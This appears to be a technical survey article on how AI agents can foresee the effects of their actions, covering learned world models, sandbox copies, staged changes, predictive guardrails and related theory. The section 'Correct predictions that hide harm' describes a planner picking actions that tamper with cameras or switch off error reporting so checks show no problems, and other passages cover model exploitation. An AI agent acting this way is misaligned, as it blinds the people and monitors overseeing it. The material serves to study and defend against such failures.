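# Simulating the Consequences of AI Actions, Compared with Model-Based Planning and Sandbox Testing

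## Ways to find out what an action will do before doing it

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model connected to tools, that works on a task by taking a series of actions, such as running a shell command, clicking a button, sending an email or moving a robot. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so engineers have developed ways to learn what an action would do before it takes effect. The agent, or a program that supervises it, can use a learned model to predict the result. It can run the action in an isolated copy of the system and observe the result. Or it can let the action run but hold back its effects until a person or a program has inspected them. Prediction comes mostly from research on planning and robot control, while the other two methods come from work on operating systems and databases. The two lines of research developed largely separately.

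In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a case they observed in practice. A user wants an agent to set up a Python environment for a project. The project's requirements do not mention a virtual environment, which is a separate Python installation that a project can change without affecting the machine's own. An agent with limited reasoning ability may then try to change the base system's Python version to get the code running. This works, but it also breaks the package managers and system services that depend on the old version, and fixing them can require reinstalling the system.

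Suppose first that a world model checks the command. A simulator is anything that takes a state and a proposed action and predicts the result without changing the real system, and a world model is a simulator learned from data. In SafePred, the world model is a language model that receives a text description of the current screen, the proposed action and the recent history, then describes the immediate change and the longer-run effect. For the Python command, a good prediction would be that the project's code will run but the package manager may afterwards stop working. The model makes this prediction without running the command, using what it learned in training about computers in general. It can therefore correctly predict a fault that will only appear next week, but it can also be wrong about this particular machine, where perhaps nothing depends on the old version.

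The next two versions of the case, one that runs the command in a copy and one that holds its effects back, are illustrations that Chen and colleagues did not test. A sandbox is an isolated environment where software can access the real system only as far as someone allows. An isolated copy is a sandbox that starts from a clone or snapshot of the real system's current state. Here the command really runs and changes the Python version, but only in the copy. The change may well finish without an error, and the damage then appears only when someone starts the package manager or one of the dependent services in the copy.

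A sandbox test also depends on how much of the system is copied. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), which presents a sandbox that can branch while running, reports that coding agents typically isolate their files with a Git feature that duplicates the project's working folder. The system's Python installation lies outside that folder, so a command that changes it will change the real installation unless something else blocks it. Newer sandboxes can copy a whole machine without duplicating every file at the start. They use copy-on-write, in which all branches share the unchanged files and the system makes a private copy of a file only when a branch first writes to it.

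Staging means holding back changes and outgoing messages until someone approves them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that writes an agent's file changes to a shadow layer, which the agent's later reads go through. If the layer covered the system's files as well as the project's, the agent would find the new Python version in place and could carry on working, while every other program on the machine still used the old one. If the agent also wrote to its user's colleagues that the environment was ready, the message would wait in an outbox. At the end, a validator checks the changes and messages together. Approval makes them permanent, and refusal rolls them back. The reviewer of the Python change would get an exact list of altered files, including the system's interpreter. The list would not show that the package manager needs the old interpreter, so someone would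 have to know that, predict it or test it. No one can recall a message after its release, so Cordon only delays such effects and keeps a record for later repair.

### States, actions and predictions

A state s is a complete description of a system at one moment. For the machine in the example, that means every file, running process and setting. An action a is whatever the agent does to the system. The real environment E turns the current state into the next in a transition, s′ = E(s, a). A simulator W takes the same inputs and returns a prediction, ŝ′ = W(s, a), without changing the real state. The letters E and W come from *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), in which agents choose an action at each step and whether to apply it in E or W. Where chance or other people affect the outcome, E gives a probability distribution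 over next states, and a single predicted state is at best one sample from it.

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has observed. Its observations are always partial. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by a company that builds three-dimensional world models, stresses that an agent never has the state itself, only observations such as a camera image or a sensor reading. In the Python case, the package manager's dependence on the old version is part of the state, but it may not appear in anything the agent has looked at.

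Fidelity is how closely W(s, a) matches E(s, a). A world model loses fidelity because it only approximates E, while an isolated copy runs the real software on a stand-in for s and loses fidelity where the stand-in is incomplete. To reduce the work of copying, Cordon leaves out folders that change constantly, including the one with a project's Git history. It also blocks network access by default. A command that depends on the missing folders or the network can behave differently in the copy.

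To predict several steps ahead, one can feed the simulator's output back into it: ŝ₁ = W(s₀, a₀), then ŝ₂ = W(ŝ₁, a₁), and so on. This sequence is called a rollout, and the number of actions in it is the horizon. With three possible actions at each step, a horizon of four gives 3⁴ = 81 different rollouts. One can also predict an action's later consequences directly, without predicting the intermediate states. Chen and colleagues do this in SafePred because they consider multi-step rollouts unreliable where an interface changes or an attacker can interfere midway. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods, which they call iterative and direct, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*.

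### Reactive and predictive guardrails

A guardrail checks an agent's proposed action before it runs. *DreamGuard* (2026) distinguishes guardrails for chatbots, which classify text as harmful or harmless, from guardrails for agents, which check an action and its effect on an outside system. A reactive guardrail decides from the current state and the action alone. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes an example. A language model receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If the label is unrelated or unsafe, the action does not run, and the agent gets a short explanation and proposes something else from the same state.

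A predictive guardrail allows, blocks or sends back an action based on its predicted consequences, W(s, a). Chen and colleagues use the Python case to argue for this design. They reason that a reactive guardrail would probably let the version change through, because when it is proposed it looks like a harmless upgrade that solves a visible problem.

A reactive rule could in principle make the same decisions as a predictive guardrail, because a world model computes its forecast from the current state, the action and the written policies. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Externally Managed Environments*, adopted in 2022, contains such a rule. Ordinary Python tools can break an operating system by altering a Python installation that the system manages, so the standard lets a distributor put a marker file in that installation. Before installing anything, an installer such as pip checks whether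 it is running outside a virtual environment and whether the marker is present. If both are true, it should stop and point the user to a virtual environment. The installer doesn't need to forecast the damage, because people worked it out beforehand and wrote a rule that checks only these two current conditions.

But the marker governs package installation, not version switching, so it would not necessarily stop the agent in the example. A forecast can identify a harm that no rule covers because nobody foresaw it. Researchers can also compare an explicit forecast with what happens afterwards, which they can't do with a bare verdict of "safe".

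Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to use a forecast of an action's effects. In the first, the agent treats the forecast as advice and may keep or change its action. In the second, every eligible action goes through a gate that can block it based on the forecast. A blocked action goes back to the agent, and any revised proposal goes through the same check.

### Sources and uses of a prediction

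Two questions sort most of the methods: where does the prediction come from, and what does someone use it for?

| Source | Choosing among actions | Vetoing one action | Testing the whole agent | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A language model predicts the page behind each link, and the agent follows the most promising one | A language model predicts that a new Python version will break the package manager, and a gate blocks the command | A language model plays the website, the tool or the user while the agent does a task | An agent practises on predicted transitions |
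| Hand-written simulator or emulator | A program searches through the moves that a game's rules allow | A physics engine shows that a robot's planned movement is infeasible | Imitation tools return programmed replies | A robot's controller practises in a physics engine |
| Isolated copy | Several branches of a desktop each try one sequence of clicks, and one branch survives | The command runs in a clone, the package manager fails there, and the real command never runs | The agent does whole tasks in a copy that the tester then discards | An agent practises in containers that reset after each attempt |

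Model-based planning chooses an action by comparing the predicted results of several candidates. Candidates can also be compared without a learned model, by running them in real copies of the environment. *TClone* (2026) forks a live desktop so that an agent can try several sequences of actions from the same browser state and keep only the branch that reaches the goal. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes making this cycle a basic service of the operating system, in which branches run in parallel and the first to commit is kept. It reports that creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds. At that speed, real copies can replace some of the predictions planners have used, provided a computer can run the actions in a copy.

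A planner needs a simulator that ranks the candidate actions correctly, while a veto needs accurate risk estimates because it compares each one with a threshold. If two actions have true risks of 0.1 and 0.3 and the simulator adds 0.4 to every estimate, the planner still picks the safer action, but a guardrail with a threshold of 0.4 blocks both, although both are acceptable. SafePred can combine the two uses, since it accepts several candidates and selects among those under its risk threshold. In their experiments, however, Chen and colleagues set the number of candidates to one, which leaves only the veto.

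Sandbox testing shows how an agent tends to behave on tasks like the tested ones, but it doesn't establish what the agent's next command will do on a particular user's machine. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes an experiment on programming agents in which each run starts from a read-only base with a fresh writable layer on top. The layer captures everything the agent writes, and the experimenters delete it before the next run. They also remove the project's history so that the agent cannot look up the official fix, and they turn off the prompts that would normally ask a person for permission. The same container software could be used to veto a single command, but it would have to start from a clone of the user's machine in its current state instead of a state chosen by the tester.

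An agent trained in a simulator can learn habits from the simulator's mistakes, and developers often accept that risk because real practice is slow and expensive. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, describes data sources ranging from real to wholly invented. At one end, a project collected 1.06 million trajectories from the real web. At the other, a language model played user, agent and environment at once and produced more than 90,000 artificial transitions.

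The table's rows are less clearly separated than its columns. The hand-written row holds the traditional simulators, which *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) groups into physics engines, game engines and reinforcement learning environments. It also holds emulators, which imitate a tool's responses without running the tool. But an emulator can be either an ordinary program or a language model, and one that is a language model is also a world model. Li and colleagues add another mixed form, in which a language model writes a program that serves as the simulator, so each prediction comes from running code.

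Staging has no row in the table because it determines what happens to a copy rather than supplying a prediction. A copy made to answer a question is discarded afterwards, while a staged copy can become the real state. Chen and colleagues, who built Cordon, argue that a sandbox alone protects the host machine but does not settle which sandboxed results should become real or which messages should be sent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for file systems, which should expose an agent's effects, make them reversible where possible, and gate those that cannot be reversed.

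### From Craik's "small-scale model" to "world model"

The idea of trying out actions on a model predates modern computers. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. He divided prediction into three steps: translating an outside process into symbols, working on those symbols to reach others, and translating the results back into events. He thought machines could do this too. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like a tide but reproduces its rise and fall. In his account, models were useful because they were cheaper and more convenient than the real thing. Shipbuilders tested the design of the *Queen Mary* with a model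 in a tank, and an engineer who can reason about a bridge doesn't have to build each possible design and send a train over it.

Craik also held that every working model breaks down somewhere, because it has properties the original lacks or is missing some that the original has. In the Python example, a world model may include a dependency that the machine does not have, and a copy of the project folder lacks the system's interpreter. Craik died at 31, before he could develop the hypothesis in detail, as Williams (2017) notes in a review of later work on the predictive mind.

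The modern technical meaning of "world model" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns from real trials and also uses a model of transitions, meaning how its actions change the environment, to plan or practise. *World Models* (2026), a broad survey, defines the term in the field's usual sense as a learned transition model together with a predictor of reward. Zhao and colleagues trace the recent work from Ha and Schmidhuber, who in 2018 trained policies on trajectories generated by a learned model, to the language models that now predict the effects of an agent's actions.

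The term has spread well beyond that meaning. *World Models* reports that it has no universally accepted definition and that people apply it to video generators that don't account for actions or rewards. World Labs sorts systems called world models into renderers, which output images; simulators, which output states; and planners, which output actions. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the planner uses the simulator to compare what different actions would lead to, and may use the renderer to generate what the agent would then see.

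Some papers use "world model" even for an exact copy of the environment. Qian and colleagues use the term interchangeably with "simulator", and in their game, navigation and robot tasks the "world model" is an isolated clone of the environment in its current state. The clone suited their question, which was whether agents make good use of foresight, but it means that their results on those tasks are not evidence about the accuracy of learned predictions.

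## Theory of acting on an imperfect simulator

A learned simulator is never exact, so anyone who acts on its predictions needs some idea of how much its errors can worsen the outcome. The clearest mathematical answer covers the modest task of estimating how well one fixed policy would perform. Errors matter more when an agent searches the predictions for the best action. When the predictions are used to veto actions that might cause rare harms, most vetoes are false alarms, even if the predictions are good.

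### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, designed an agent that builds a model of an unknown environment while exploring it. Their simulation lemma shows how accurate the model must be before the agent can rely on a plan made in it. They stated the lemma for the error in each transition probability over a fixed number of steps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves it in a form that is easier to work with.

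In this form, the agent receives a reward between 0 and R at each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes each reward count γ times as much as it would have one step earlier. The value of a policy is its expected sum of discounted rewards. No policy's value can exceed R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ). The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is a rough horizon, equal to 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

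The simulator W has the right rewards but slightly wrong transitions. For every state and action, the probability it gives to any set of next states differs from the true probability under E by at most e. Statisticians call the largest such difference the total variation distance, and one can think of e as the share of probability that W puts in the wrong place. The error in the value of any fixed policy then has a limit:

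|V_E(s) − V_W(s)| ≤ γeR / (1 − γ)²

To derive it, write each value as the present reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Here E(s′) and W(s′) are the probabilities of the next state when the agent follows the policy from s:

V_E(s) = r(s) + γ Σ E(s′) V_E(s′)

V_W(s) = r(s) + γ Σ W(s′) V_W(s′)

Subtract the second line from the first, then add and subtract γ Σ W(s′) V_E(s′):

V_E(s) − V_W(s) = γ Σ [E(s′) − W(s′)] V_E(s′) + γ Σ W(s′) [V_E(s′) − V_W(s′)]

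The first sum is at most eR/(1 − γ), because W misplaces at most e of the probability and no state has a value above R/(1 − γ). The second sum is an average of value errors, so it is at most D, the largest value error in any state. So D ≤ γeR/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma.

In a University of Washington lecture, Jamieson gives the result as an equality rather than a bound. The total error equals a discounted sum of the one-step errors in the states that the policy visits in the simulation, so errors about states it never reaches there don't add to the total.

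With e = 0.01 and R = 1, the lemma limits the value error to 0.9 out of a maximum of 10 at γ = 0.9, but to 99 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, which rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced part of this weakness to the proof. The proof allows the simulator to misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, so over a long horizon the total exceeds 100%. They instead tracked how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap after t steps, which is at least (1 − e)^t, and obtained the tightest bound possible without further assumptions. They also showed that an agent following the policy that is best in the simulator loses at most twice the value error, compared with the one that is best in reality.

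| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Error limit, simulation lemma | Error limit, Lobel and Parr | Largest loss from following the simulator's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.65 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |

Even the improved bound leaves an error of about half the maximum at the longer horizon. In Lobel and Parr's example, the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step, forever, while each step in the simulator has a 1% chance of leading to a state with no reward and no exit. The bound is the same if the two environments are swapped, so a simulator can be just as wrong if it overlooks a 1% chance per step of permanent failure, such as the agent breaking a machine beyond repair.

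The assumption about e is strong because it has to hold for every state and action, while developers train a world model to be accurate on average over the data they collected. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the lemma that measures error on the training data but needs an extra term for how far the agent's policy departs from the policy that gathered the data. Kearns and Singh also assumed a finite number of states and an agent that observes the full state, but an agent on a real computer sees only a small part of it.

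### Errors over many steps

If a world model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, a 50-step rollout is entirely correct with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the conditions for this calculation, which are that each step fails independently with the same probability and that the final answer is right only if every step is.

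If errors are not independent, 99% average accuracy could mean that anywhere from 50% to 99% of rollouts are fully correct. The figure is 50% if no rollout contains more than one error, and 99% if all the errors fall in the same few rollouts. Two papers on language models suggest that errors do cluster, although both studied models producing long outputs, not models predicting states. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models were more likely to err once their own earlier output contained mistakes. Larger models still showed this effect, but the Qwen3 models did not when they reasoned before answering. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), by a group of independent researchers, argues that only 5% to 10% of the tokens in a long text depend on distant context, so reliability depends on a few decisions. If only five of the 50 steps are hard, each with 99% accuracy, and the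 others are certain, about 95% of rollouts (0.99⁵) would be fully correct.

An early error also need not ruin a prediction, because the system's own behaviour may shrink it. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a short proof for systems whose states have a distance between them, such as the positions and speeds of a robot. Suppose each prediction is off by at most ε, and one real step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. The error after k + 1 steps is then at most ε plus L times the error after k steps. Starting from zero, this gives

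error after k steps ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

With ε = 0.01 and k = 50, the limit is 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1 and 11.6 for L = 1.1. A room with a thermostat is like the first case, since two slightly different temperatures drift together. A pole balanced on its end is like the third. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) compared how the system, the data and the training affect prediction error, using simulated and real systems. The system's own dynamics had the strongest influence on the size and shape of the error.

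Software fits this assumption badly. One wrong character in a path can make a command delete a different folder, so a tiny difference in the state can produce a difference one step later that is too large for any moderate L to bound. But many mistakes in a predicted screen, such as the wrong button colour, don't affect anything that follows.

One can also avoid feeding a model's faulty predictions back into it. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) does this by training a model to predict the outcome of a whole sequence of actions at once, much as SafePred skips the intermediate steps. The outcomes of sequences are harder to learn than those of single actions, because there are many more sequences.

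### Choosing the action that looks best

Choosing the action with the best prediction introduces a bias, even when each prediction is unbiased. Suppose there are ten ways to repair a Python installation, and each would really take 20 minutes. A simulator estimates the times with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The agent picks the method with the lowest estimate, which averages 12.3 minutes, so it underestimates the repair time by 7.7 minutes on average.

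Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They calculated an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations with three equally good options and 1.54 with ten. Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that, when estimates are unbiased, the chosen option's true value is no higher than its estimate on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

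The curse grows with the number of candidates. Choosing among three actions at each of four steps gives 81 possible rollouts. If their errors were independent, the best would look about 2.4 standard deviations too good. Many rollouts share their first steps and therefore some of their errors, which weakens the effect.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published on the same bias in 2007, points out that the agent in such cases expects too much from its choice but doesn't choose badly. In the repair example, all ten options were equally good, so it didn't matter which one the agent chose. The agent can choose badly when the simulator estimates some actions much more accurately than others. Suppose a familiar action has a true value of 1, which the simulator estimates exactly, and nine unfamiliar ones have a true value of 0, which it estimates with a standard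 deviation of 1. The agent will choose a worthless action over the good one if at least one of the nine appears better, which has a probability of 1 − 0.841⁹, or 79%.

*RENEW* (2026) describes model exploitation in reinforcement learning, where a policy trained inside a world model can find transitions that the model gets wrong and collect high rewards that do not exist in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation precisely as a reversal of the true order of two policies, so that an agent moves to a worse policy because it scores higher in the model. Trial and error in the real environment would correct this mistake, but an agent that practises only in the model would not discover it.

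A cautious agent can discount estimates it has little reason to believe. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation. In the example above, an agent that halves its estimates for unfamiliar actions makes the bad choice 19% of the time instead of 79%. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers can train an ensemble of models on the same task and have the agent treat an action as uncertain when their predictions disagree. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) summarises several ways to use such uncertainty estimates, including MOPO, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward, and MOReL, which discourages policies from entering uncertain regions. Kearns and Singh had already used a similar method. Their agent plans in a model where every transition out of the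 well-explored states leads to a dead end that gives no reward, so the model cannot predict rewards in places the agent barely knows. An ensemble can fail to detect errors because models trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way and therefore agree.

Developers also keep rollouts short. *Physical AI* (2026) describes MBPO, which branches short rollouts from states that the agent actually visited. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, such methods use fewer than about ten steps because of the quadratic growth in the simulation lemma. However, a short rollout cannot show consequences that occur after it ends.

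Finally, an agent can replan by taking one real step, observing the true state and starting a new prediction from there, so that earlier errors do not build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one simulated task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that the short horizon and the replanning explain this. Replanning works well for a pendulum because the agent can try again after a bad step, but it cannot prevent an action from doing irreversible damage, because the agent can correct its prediction only after it has acted.

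A veto that uses the same world model as the planner has the same problem. The planner tends to pick actions whose risk the model underestimates, and the veto then relies on the same low estimates. At that point, a check with different errors, such as a run in an isolated copy, is more useful than a second query to the same model.

### False alarms when harm is rare

A predictive guardrail that works well in a test can still raise mostly false alarms in use. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful. The guardrail has a risk recall of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the truly harmful actions, and it also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

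| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,088 alarms, 90 are true, or about 4%. Perfect recall would raise this to 5%. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, 98% of the same guardrail's alarms would be true, so the share of true alarms on a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to the share in deployment.

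*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about alarms for computer break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two attacks, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every attack and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, only about two thirds of its alarms would be real. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected the person on duty to stop responding. His attack rate rests on assumptions, and the figure of 1 in 1,000 used here is also only an illustration.

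The same table gives a more favourable result for the guardrail. Among the actions it lets through, about 1 in 9,800 is harmful instead of 1 in 1,000, so blocking every flagged action stops nine tenths of the harmful actions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much disruption a false alarm causes. If a blocked action goes back to the agent, which proposes something else, the disruption may be small. But at a 2% false-alarm rate, a harmless task of 50 actions has a 64% chance of at least one interruption, if the alarms are independent. If each alarm goes to a person, Axelsson's worry applies.

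A second check can filter out many of the false alarms. If the 2,088 flagged actions go through another check with the same recall and false-alarm rate, and the two checks' errors are independent, 81 true alarms and about 40 false ones remain. Two thirds of the alarms are then true, though recall falls to 81%. Running a command in an isolated copy takes more resources than predicting its result, but if it is used only as the second check, only one action in 48 needs it. Independence is doubtful if both checks use similar language models, but more plausible if a real run follows a prediction, because an isolated copy fails for different reasons, such as a missing service.

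### Correct predictions that hide harm

Acting on a simulator's predictions can be dangerous even when they are correct. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted images look good to people. Some sequences of actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model predicts these images correctly, and the planner chooses such a sequence because the images look good.

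A computer agent could do something similar on a small scale. If a guardrail judges actions by the predicted error messages, a command that switches off error reporting gets a perfect score. A more accurate simulator does not help, and neither does a sandbox by itself, because a tester who looks only at the error log of an isolated copy will also see no errors. Like the optimizer's curse, the problem grows with search, because a planner that tries more action sequences is more likely to find one where the observations look good but the state is bad.

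Christiano and colleagues see a possible solution in what the model already knows. To predict the camera image correctly, it must in some form represent that someone has tampered with the camera, but how to extract this knowledge is an open problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained language models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes usually recovered the right answer even when the model's output was false. This is somewhat encouraging, but the experimenters had planted the errors and knew the right answers, whereas in the hard case nobody can check them.

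A more practical reply is to observe more. A reviewer who receives a full list of altered files, as in Cordon, would see that the agent had changed the logging settings. This works well for changes on a computer, since an operating system can record every write to disk, but less well for effects on people or on other companies' systems, where no such record exists. The objection is therefore strongest where someone judges the result by a few signals that the agent can influence.

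### Predictive models inside capable agents

Some agents act without any explicit simulator, and a long-standing view in robotics, which Rodney Brooks put forward in 1991, is that they need none because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this has limits. Their theorem covers agents that pursue goals made of several sub-goals in order, and the depth n is the largest number of sub-goals. If an agent's chance of reaching any such goal is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, then its behaviour determines the probability P of every transition, with an error of at most

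√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof derives these probabilities from the agent's choices. To find out how often a lever opens a door, for instance, one could set a goal that the agent can meet either by opening the door at most 30 times in 50 pulls or by opening it more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the more likely option. If the threshold of 30 is then varied, the value at which the agent's choice switches gives an estimate of the probability. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and a faultless agent, the formula limits the error to 0.1.

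Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The extracted model's error fell as the agents mastered deeper goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's condition. They also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model.

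The formula allows large relative errors for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the same faultless agent may be off by 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem and still lack any usable estimate of the probability of a rare disaster, which is the estimate most important for a safety check.

The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite, that its rules never change, that the agent fully observes it, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last condition excludes environments with irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Predicting consequences before acting matters most in those environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption of full observation and requires competence at a narrower set of goals.

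Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract such models from capable agents and use them to check the agents' plans. They also stress that the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information. The theorem does not show that the agent consults this information before acting, so a capable agent may still cause a harm it could have foreseen from what it knows.

### Quantities that need measurement

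The formulas above require values for the one-step error, the dependence between errors and the share of harmful actions. In robotics, engineers can sometimes bound the error for a known machine and derive formal guarantees from that bound. Nobody has such a bound for a language model that predicts what a command will do on an arbitrary computer, so researchers measure the model's accuracy on samples, predicting one or several steps ahead.

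The lemma needs an error limit that holds for every state and action, but a test gives an average over the cases someone chose, so a measured accuracy of 99% does not establish that e = 0.01. A planner also favours actions the model overrates, so the model's accuracy on ordinary actions may overstate its accuracy on the ones the agent takes. A fair test would draw its cases from the planner's choices and include harmful outcomes at the rate the agent meets them in use.

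## Robots and controllers that check actions against an internal model

Engineers can write a good simulator by hand for a small robot on a flat floor, because the robot's movements follow known rules and cameras can track everything nearby. Such robots gave researchers an early chance to test real machines that predict the results of their actions. Control engineers have also proved that some machines will stay safe if their models are accurate enough. Proposals for language-model agents and for advanced AI in general also check actions against a model, but that model is much harder to build.

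### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, gave a robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. It starts from the current positions of the robot and everyone nearby, simulates each possible next action, and scores the outcome for the robot and for the others. It then passes all the scores to the controller, which selects an action.

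In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide before the person reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls |

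If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to the person. Here it turns right and collides with her.

The team tested this with wheeled robots in an arena about two metres by two. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software, and a second robot, which could not detect it, played the person. Overhead cameras tracked both robots. Every half second, the engine discarded its predictions and started again from the measured positions. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each half second it could simulate about 30 possible actions for 10 seconds each.

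When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. With the second robot present, the first cut across its path every time, which triggered the second robot's obstacle avoidance and turned it away from the hole. The team then added a third robot, so that two were heading for the hole at once. In 33 runs, the first robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. In the blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) explains that the first robot had enough time to save one of them even in the 14 failures, but it set off towards one, turned towards the other and arrived too late for either.

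The simulator foresaw the danger in these runs, but each forecast assumed that the robot would carry out an action for ten seconds, when it actually chose again every half second. A rule to finish one rescue before starting another might have prevented many of the failures. Winfield's team deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two rescues, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. The problem returned when they repeated the test with humanoid robots, and the rescuer switched from one robot to the other in three of five trials (Winfield, 2018, *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*).

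In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) ran a larger experiment to measure how much the engine improved safety. They sent a robot down a corridor where five others were moving, 54 times with the engine and 54 times without it. They counted time as unsafe whenever another robot was within 22 cm.

| | Without engine | With engine |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe time, real robots | 25.2% | 2.0% |
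| Unsafe time, simulated robots | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Time to cross, real robots | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |
| Distance covered, real robots | 1.9 m | 2.7 m |

The measured unsafe time fell to 2%, not to zero as Winfield's 2018 overview reports. With the engine, real robots spent about six times as much of their time in danger as simulated ones did, although both ran the same control code. The comparison with a robot lacking the engine also favours the engine. That robot relied on infrared sensors with a range of a few centimetres, so it could not detect most breaches of the 22 cm limit, while the engine received every robot's position from the cameras. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better information rather than prediction.

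The other robots in the corridor were easy to predict because they did not predict anything themselves. Winfield also describes a test in which two robots with consequence engines approached each other. They passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the fifth, each predicted that the other would keep going straight, and both turned into the same space before finding a way past.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the method to humanoid robots and added spoken orders. Their program scores safety by the predicted distance d, in metres, from a dangerous spot:

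safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives a score of 0.08 at the spot itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If an action would leave the person's score at 0.75 or below, the program considers only that score. Otherwise, it considers the robot's own safety and whether the robot is obeying an order. In four experiments, the robot avoided danger when nothing else was at stake, walked into danger when ordered to, and intercepted another robot that was walking into danger, even when it had orders to go elsewhere.

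A robot can use the same predictions to help or to harm. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had a robot and its partner play a game with one rewarded and one penalised button. The robot predicted which button its partner was approaching and pointed out the right one if necessary. When they changed one line of code to use the robot's own score, the robot took the reward for itself. When they changed that line to use the partner's score with a minus sign, the robot pointed to the wrong button. All three versions used the same simulator, so its accuracy could not determine whether the robot helped or harmed its partner.

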